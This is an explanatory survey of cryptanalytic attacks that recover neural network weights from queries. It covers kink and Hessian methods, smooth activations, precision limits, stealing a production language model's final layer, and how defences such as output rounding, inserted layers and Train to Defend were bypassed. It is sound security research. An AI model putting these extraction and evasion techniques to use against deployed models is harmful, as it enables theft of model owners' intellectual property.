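Smooth activations do not prevent weight recovery in general. Hessian methods for smooth networks already existed by 2023, when Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote, correctly, that their own attack could not extend to activations such as the sigmoid, which have no abrupt bends. The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues has the same limitation because it relies on the network being piecewise linear.

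In 2026, Asselineau and colleagues extended the geometric approach to smooth activations. Their attack recovers weights and biases in deep networks with GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other activations that become almost linear outside a narrow curved zone. It compares neighbouring linear zones and uses higher derivatives, so it doesn't need an abrupt kink.

Kink-based recovery can still work with GELU because GELU nearly matches ReLU away from zero. The two differ by only about 10⁻⁶ at z = 5 or z = −5, and beyond about ±8 the difference is close to the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. Suppose an attacker moves the input so that one neuron's pre-activation goes from −10 to 10 while every other neuron stays on a nearly straight part of its curve. The gradient of the output then changes by the neuron's outgoing weight times its incoming weights, as it would at a ReLU kink. The two straight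 pieces, if extended, meet where the pre-activation is zero, which gives the bias.

Inside the curved zone, the attacker can learn something that a ReLU never reveals. Let a be the outgoing weight, and let p be the absolute change in pre-activation per unit step. Crossing the zone changes the slope by a·p, while the second derivative at its centre is about 0.8·a·p². Dividing one by the other gives p, and so the length of the weight vector. The neuron's sign is still missing, because GELU and SiLU satisfy

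s(z) − s(−z) = z,

just as the ReLU does. Asselineau and colleagues call activations of this kind affine-symmetric.

It is hard to find inputs at which only one neuron is in its curved zone, because at ordinary inputs many pre-activations are within a few units of zero. Moving far from the origin helps, because the distances between boundaries grow while the width of each zone stays the same. But the outputs grow too, which leaves fewer digits of precision for small differences. SiLU needs wider spacing between boundaries than GELU because it still differs from a ReLU by about 0.03 at z = ±5.

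A sigmoid's slope is zero on both sides of its curved zone, so comparing the gradients on the two sides doesn't reveal the neuron's weights. But the output differs by a constant between the two sides, and the gradient inside the zone differs from the gradient outside by a multiple of the weights. Higher derivatives also help, because if every other neuron is in a straight zone, the Hessian contains only this neuron's rank-one matrix, which then doesn't have to be separated from the others.

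Asselineau and colleagues found that signatures are easier to recover for several of these activations than for ReLUs. One likely reason is that smooth neurons don't switch off abruptly. An inactive ReLU leaves a gap in the next layer's signatures, but a GELU neuron with pre-activation −1 still has a slope of about −0.08, so its outgoing weights affect the measurement. A sigmoid neuron near the middle of its range also passes changes on. However, the attacker has to allow for the curvature these earlier neurons add, and neurons deep in a flat zone still leave gaps.

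The attack can also identify an activation that the attacker doesn't know, because the shape of a single neuron's response is enough to distinguish many candidates. The second derivative of a GELU peaks where the pre-activation is zero and dips below zero on each side, to a depth of about 14% of the peak's height. For SiLU the dips are about 7%, and softplus has none. A sigmoid's second derivative has opposite signs on the two sides of zero. These proportions don't depend on the neuron's weights, which only stretch the curve. Asselineau and colleagues conclude that neither a smooth activation nor a secret one effectively protects a network.

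Qi and colleagues give attacks, for both raw outputs and labels, on networks whose activations are neither entirely smooth nor built like a ReLU. One such activation is ELU, which equals z for positive z and α(eᶻ − 1) for negative z. With the common choice α = 1, its slope is continuous but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0. The Hessian therefore jumps by a multiple of one neuron's rank-one matrix, even though other neurons also contribute curvature. SELU, a rescaled ELU with a larger α, has an ordinary kink at zero as well as a curved side.

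A step function, which Qi and colleagues also consider, outputs one value for negative inputs and another for positive ones. Its jumps are easy to find, and enough points on a first-layer neuron's boundary determine its weights up to scale. But deeper layers lose information. If h₁ and h₂ are first-layer outputs of 0 or 1, then 2h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 and 3h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 are each positive exactly when h₁ = 1. A second-layer step neuron therefore gives the same output whether its weight on h₁ is 2 or 3, so the attacker can't tell which weight the original had.

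The next table shows what marks a neuron under each activation. The outer slopes are the slopes far to the left and right of zero.

| Activation | Outer slopes | What marks a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 and 1 | slope jumps at zero |
| SELU | 0 and 1.05 | slope jumps at zero |
| ELU with α = 1 | 0 and 1 | second derivative jumps at zero |
| GELU, SiLU, softplus | 0 and 1 | slope changes gradually across a zone |
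| sigmoid, tanh | 0 and 0 | output changes gradually across a zone |
| step | 0 and 0 | output jumps at zero |
| quadratic | no straight zone | nothing, because the curvature is the same everywhere |

The methods also differ in the queries they need and in what they recover. Locating kinks still recovers the weights of trained networks most precisely. The strongest theorem here for smooth activations covers random networks with one hidden layer, and the two attacks on transformer blocks need direct access to the block. In the table below, a dash means there is no comparable figure or proof.

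| Method | Signal | Queries | Precision | Depth reached | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, ReLU | kinks | 3 million for 784-128-1 | largest weight error 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | three hidden layers, eight in later work | – |
| Fornasier and colleagues, tanh | space of Hessians | about 20 million for 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons | all weights and biases found | one hidden layer | proof for random weights, if the Hessians vary enough |
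| Hasan and Vassilev, GELU and SiLU | Hessians of several outputs | 8,193 for the directions | average alignment 0.92 and 0.94 | one isolated block | no other solution close by, if a rank condition holds |
| Shi and Fu, gated units | Hessians and outputs at x and −x | – | median output error 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 9 × 10⁻⁶ in high precision | one isolated block | – |
| Martinelli and colleagues, any activation | outputs on ordinary images | one per training image | average cosine distance about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | three hidden layers | every neuron appears in a copy that fits perfectly |
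| Asselineau and colleagues, GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and others | straight zones and higher derivatives | – | – | deep networks | – |

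## What stops these methods on networks in use?

Most of the obstacles on networks in use are unrelated to security. These networks compute with fewer digits than the ones in the experiments, accept a narrower range of inputs, and are much larger and less regular. Researchers have also proposed defences, but later attacks have got past most of those tested against a real attack.

### How rounding limits a slope

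The attacker estimates a slope by subtracting two outputs and dividing by the distance L between the inputs. If each output can be wrong by η, the slope can be wrong by up to

2η/L.

Abad and colleagues use this bound to argue for long steps. Rounding to the nearest available number gives an η of half the spacing between neighbouring numbers, so the slope error can be as large as the spacing divided by L. For an output between 1 and 2:

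| Arithmetic | Spacing | Slope error with a step of 0.001 | Step needed for a slope error of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 |
| 16-bit | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.98 | about 980 |

The step also must stay within one linear region. A step of 0.12 often will, but a step of 980 would cross many boundaries in any network of useful size. Real errors are larger than these because the network also rounds its intermediate results.

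In 16-bit arithmetic, the attacker can't submit a small change to an input. The next number after 1 is about 1.001, and Qaiss and colleagues point out that the next one after 8 is 8.0078. Rounding also removes small contributions inside the network, where 8 + 0.003 becomes 8. As a result, the network's output changes in steps when viewed at a fine scale, and most of these jumps are not caused by a neuron switching.

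Rounding also makes it harder to tell whether a step has crossed a boundary. In 32-bit arithmetic, about half of the steps that Abad and colleagues' program accepted had crossed one, compared with none of the 14,400 it accepted in 64-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the best method they tried on trained networks produced weights with a median cosine distance of 0.33 from the true weights, an angle of about 48 degrees.

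### Why the errors multiply

A small measurement error becomes a large weight error when the attacker's equations are nearly the same. Suppose that the true weights are (1, 1) and two measurements give

w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 2.01.

If the second measurement is 2.011 instead, the solution becomes (0.9, 1.1), so an error of 0.001 has grown to 0.1. Such equations are more likely in deeper layers, where the attacker can move the incoming values in fewer independent directions. The equations also contain the errors from every layer recovered so far.

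In the 2020 attack, the error grew about a hundredfold from the first layer to the second when the attacker skipped the refinement step. If it grew that much at every layer, an error of 10⁻¹¹ would reach 10⁻³ after four more layers. An error of 8 × 10⁻⁴, the smallest that Abad and colleagues reached on trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, would grow to 8% after one more layer and make the layer after that unrecoverable. Most demonstrations use 64-bit arithmetic for this reason, but networks in use commonly run in 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time.

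Rarely active neurons increase the number of queries needed. If a newly found kink belongs to the hardest neuron to find with probability p, the attacker must find 1/p kinks on average to get one from that neuron. Even if all the neurons were equally easy to find, p would shrink as the network got wider.

Wider networks also have kinks that are closer together. If a line segment of length 100 crosses 100,000 boundaries, the average gap between them is 0.001. By the table above, a step that fits into this gap gives a slope error of up to 10⁻⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. Moving further from the origin widens the gaps but again loses digits of precision.

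### What is different about language models?

A user can't search along a line u + tv in a language model's input, because the input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model looks up a stored vector for each token, and the user can't change that vector. A user can replace "cat" with "dog" but can't enter a point a thousandth of the way between their vectors. Some models also accept images, but a pixel value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range. The same limit applies to any image classifier that accepts only ordinary image files.

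Some normalisation layers remove the flat pieces that kink methods need. A common kind divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13). Its output follows a curve as one entry changes. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, doesn't cause this problem because it uses stored averages after training. This makes it an affine step that the attacker can merge with a neighbouring layer.

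Attention layers, which let each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens, are also curved. They compute a weighted average whose weights depend exponentially on products of two quantities that both change with the input. A language model with attention layers is therefore not piecewise linear, even if its feed-forward blocks use ReLUs. Wang, Lei and colleagues address attention in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (2026), which *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* cites among recent attacks on other architectures.

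The smooth or gated activations in feed-forward blocks are a smaller obstacle, because attackers with direct access to such blocks can already recover them.

Size would be a problem even without these differences. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per weight on its largest one-layer network. At that rate, a model with a billion weights, which is small for a language model, would need 30 billion queries. At the rate of Liu and colleagues' eight-layer runs, it would need 40 trillion. These figures only scale up the query counts and assume the methods would work at all.

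### A layer that linear algebra can recover

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial language models with the access an ordinary user has. They used the models' outputs, but not kinks.

This layer, called the projection layer, multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The vocabulary has many more tokens than h has entries, so the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose there are three tokens and h has two entries, and that three prompts produce the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4). The third score is always the sum of the first two, so the scores vary in only two independent directions. The number of independent directions gives the size of h, whatever the rest of the model does.

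For a real model, the attacker collects more score vectors than h has entries, puts them in a matrix and computes its singular value decomposition. The number of singular values clearly above zero is the size of h. The corresponding singular vectors give W up to an unknown invertible matrix G, because WG and G⁻¹h produce the same scores as W and h.

The attack works with token inputs because it can use any sufficiently varied set of prompts. It doesn't rely on tiny differences between outputs, so rounding does much less harm. The services didn't return all the scores, but they returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise the score of any token. The attackers could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising those of different tokens in turn.

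Carlini, Paleka and colleagues spent less than $20 to extract the whole projection matrices of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose hidden vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They also found the size of h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The method stops at the first nonlinear step behind the projection layer, so it doesn't provide the direct access that the 2026 attacks on feed-forward blocks need.

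### Labels only, or noisy outputs

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues suggested defending networks by detecting attacks, adding noise, or returning only the label. They expected any of these to break their attack easily but tested none.

Returning only labels makes these attacks take more queries but doesn't rule them out. Attackers have recovered small networks from labels alone, although the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 took about 13 times as many queries as with full outputs. Users still get the same predicted classes, but they lose the scores that show how confident the network is.

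The server can add random noise to each output. An attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, but averaging n answers reduces the noise only by a factor of √n. Reducing its standard deviation from 0.001 to 10⁻⁸ would take 10¹⁰ repetitions of every query. Longer steps would lower this number, since the slope error also depends on the step length L.

A server that adds noise to its answers could stop an attacker from averaging it out over repeated queries by always giving the same answer to the same input. The attacker would then have to average over nearby inputs instead. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja (2026), in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, warn that noise which doesn't average out may harm ordinary users in ways that are hard to measure. They didn't test noise, so it is unclear how much noise a server would need and how many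 predictions would change.

### Rounding on purpose

A server can also round its outputs deliberately. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) against an attack that solves equations in the returned probabilities. Rounding to two or three decimal places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used labels alone.

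Noman and colleagues, in a student project at MIT, tested rounding as a defense against the 2020 kink attack. Their server computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds only the final output, to a multiple of s = 2¹⁻ᴺ for a setting of N bits. At 32 bits, s is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The original attack compares outputs that differ by about 10⁻¹¹, so rounding usually makes them equal. The attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or fewer.

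Rounding the weights instead gave much less protection, and the attack still worked almost perfectly at 16 bits. A network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, so the attacker recovers the rounded weights.

Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack to rounded outputs. Along a line, the rounded output is a staircase with steps of height s. The attacker takes two inputs a distance 2R apart, counts how many steps the output has climbed between them, and estimates the slope as

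(number of steps × s)/(2R).

The program widens the interval until the output has risen by at least 64 steps, which keeps the relative error below about 1.5%. It also checks the midpoint for signs of a kink. If the slope is 0.5, the interval must be about 0.001 long at 18 bits, 0.004 at 16 bits and 1 at 8 bits.

| Setting | Mean relative change in output | Original attack | Adapted attack, 20-10-1 | Adapted attack, 40-20-1 |
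|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 bits | – | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 bits | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 bits | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The adapted attack counts as successful as long as the copy's average relative error is below 50%. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of about 10⁻⁴, far larger than those of the original attack on exact outputs. On an 80-40-1 network, the error rose from 12% at 32 bits to 68% at 16 bits, while the number of queries rose from 7.7 million to 31.5 million.

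Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding has a drawback, because a safe setting has to be coarser than 32 bits. The limit is given as 18 bits in the abstract and 16 in the main text. But even at 16 bits, the outputs change by only a few parts in a million, which would hardly ever change a predicted class.

Whether 16-bit precision protects a network is less certain. Noman and colleagues attribute the failures at 16 bits to the interval no longer fitting into one linear region. But an interval of 0.004 should fit easily into one region of a network with 10 or 20 neurons. Their single run on a network with two hidden layers (10-15-15-1) also gave errors of 11% to 12% at 32, 16 and 8 bits alike. The limit may therefore come from their program, and a better program might get past it.

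### Inserting layers that add kinks

Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, propose hiding the original kinks among new ones. They insert a small convolutional network between two layers of the original network and train it to pass its input on almost unchanged. Its ReLUs add kinks that the attacker must also sort and measure.

Chabanne and colleagues train the inserted network to reproduce its input plus a fixed random pattern, and keep its biases small or set them to zero, which forces the new boundaries to cut across the old ones. An exact copy of the input would not help, because the inserted network's kinks could all lie far outside the usual range. For example, ReLU(x + 100) − 100 equals x for every x above −100, and its only kink is at −100.

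In tests on LeNet networks trained on MNIST, inserting one network lowered accuracy from 98.78% to between 98.50% and 98.70%. In a version with batch normalisation, accuracy went from 99.11% to between 96.64% and 99.24%, depending on where and how the insertion was made. The extra layers also slow every prediction.

Chabanne and colleagues altered images so that the original network misclassified them, then counted how many the protected network classified correctly. It got 12% to 39% right with one inserted network and up to 43% with several, which shows that the boundaries between classes moved. They didn't run an extraction attack, so the results don't show that the weights became harder to recover. The protected network is still a ReLU network, and an attacker who recovers it with the extra layers included has a working copy. The added depth might still help, since depth limits current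 attacks.

They also suggest swapping the inserted layers between queries, so that the attacker's measurements would come from slightly different functions. This might harm the attack more than extra kinks would, but they did not test it either.

### Training neurons to resemble each other

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, change the training so that the neurons in a layer have similar weights. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

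loss + λ·Σ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over pairs of neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The finished network needs no extra computation. Kurian and Aysu argue that similar neurons switch together, so a measurement at a kink mixes their weights. For instance, if neurons with weights (1, 2) and (1, 2.1) and outgoing weights 2 and 3 both switch within one step, the attacker measures

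2·(1, 2) + 3·(1, 2.1) = (5, 10.3).

The ratio is 2.06, which belongs to neither neuron.

The argument fails if the two neurons have identical weights, because the mixture then has the right ratio. A single neuron can replace both if they also share a bias. If their biases differ, their boundaries are parallel but separate, so a small enough step crosses only one.

Kurian and Aysu tested 13 networks, six trained on random data and seven on MNIST. The attack took between 14 minutes and 4 hours without the defence, but had not succeeded after 48 hours with it. The defence changed accuracy on MNIST by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. They acknowledged that it makes the search harder in practice but gives no theoretical protection. They also argued that protecting the first layer is enough, because the attacker needs it to recover the rest.

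In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend* showed that the attack had failed for a different reason. The paper counted how often a measuring step crossed more than one first-layer boundary on six protected MNIST networks. This never happened with steps of up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, in more than 100,000 measurements per network. With steps of 10⁻³, it happened between 19 and 10,385 times. The individual measurements were therefore sound when the steps were small.

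The error came from how the attack program grouped measurements by neuron. For a network with 784 inputs, it assigned two measurements to the same neuron if as few as ten weight ratios agreed, and similar neurons often share that many. In the network with 64 neurons per layer, the program merged all 64 first-layer neurons into one group. It made no such errors on the unprotected networks.

A stricter comparison that uses all the measured weights and the bias raised first-layer recovery from 0% to 100% on all six networks. The largest relative error was 2⁻²²·²⁷, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The test covers only the first layer's signatures, so it is still unknown whether the signs and later layers of a protected network are harder to recover. But the first layer no longer protects the later layers, as Kurian and Aysu relied on it to do.

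### Watching the queries

Kink attacks send unusual inputs that look like static, often in nearly identical pairs and sometimes with values far outside the normal range. A server could reject out-of-range values, look for near-duplicates or limit the number of queries. At ten queries per second, the 300 million queries that Liu and colleagues used on their small MNIST network would take almost a year.

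None of the work described here tests a detector against a kink attack, so the rates of missed attacks and false alarms are unknown. A detector that flags similar queries could block legitimate users, such as those sending neighbouring frames of a video, which are nearly identical. An attacker could spread queries over many accounts or use longer steps so that the queries look less alike. *Breaking TraintoDefend* explicitly excludes query filtering, rate limits and monitoring from its threat model. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with rate limits or query auditing, because coarser rounding forces the adapted attack to send more queries.

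Detection would be less effective against attackers who train a copy on the network's answers. Martinelli and colleagues recovered small networks this way using only ordinary images as queries, so a detector would find nothing unusual in their inputs.
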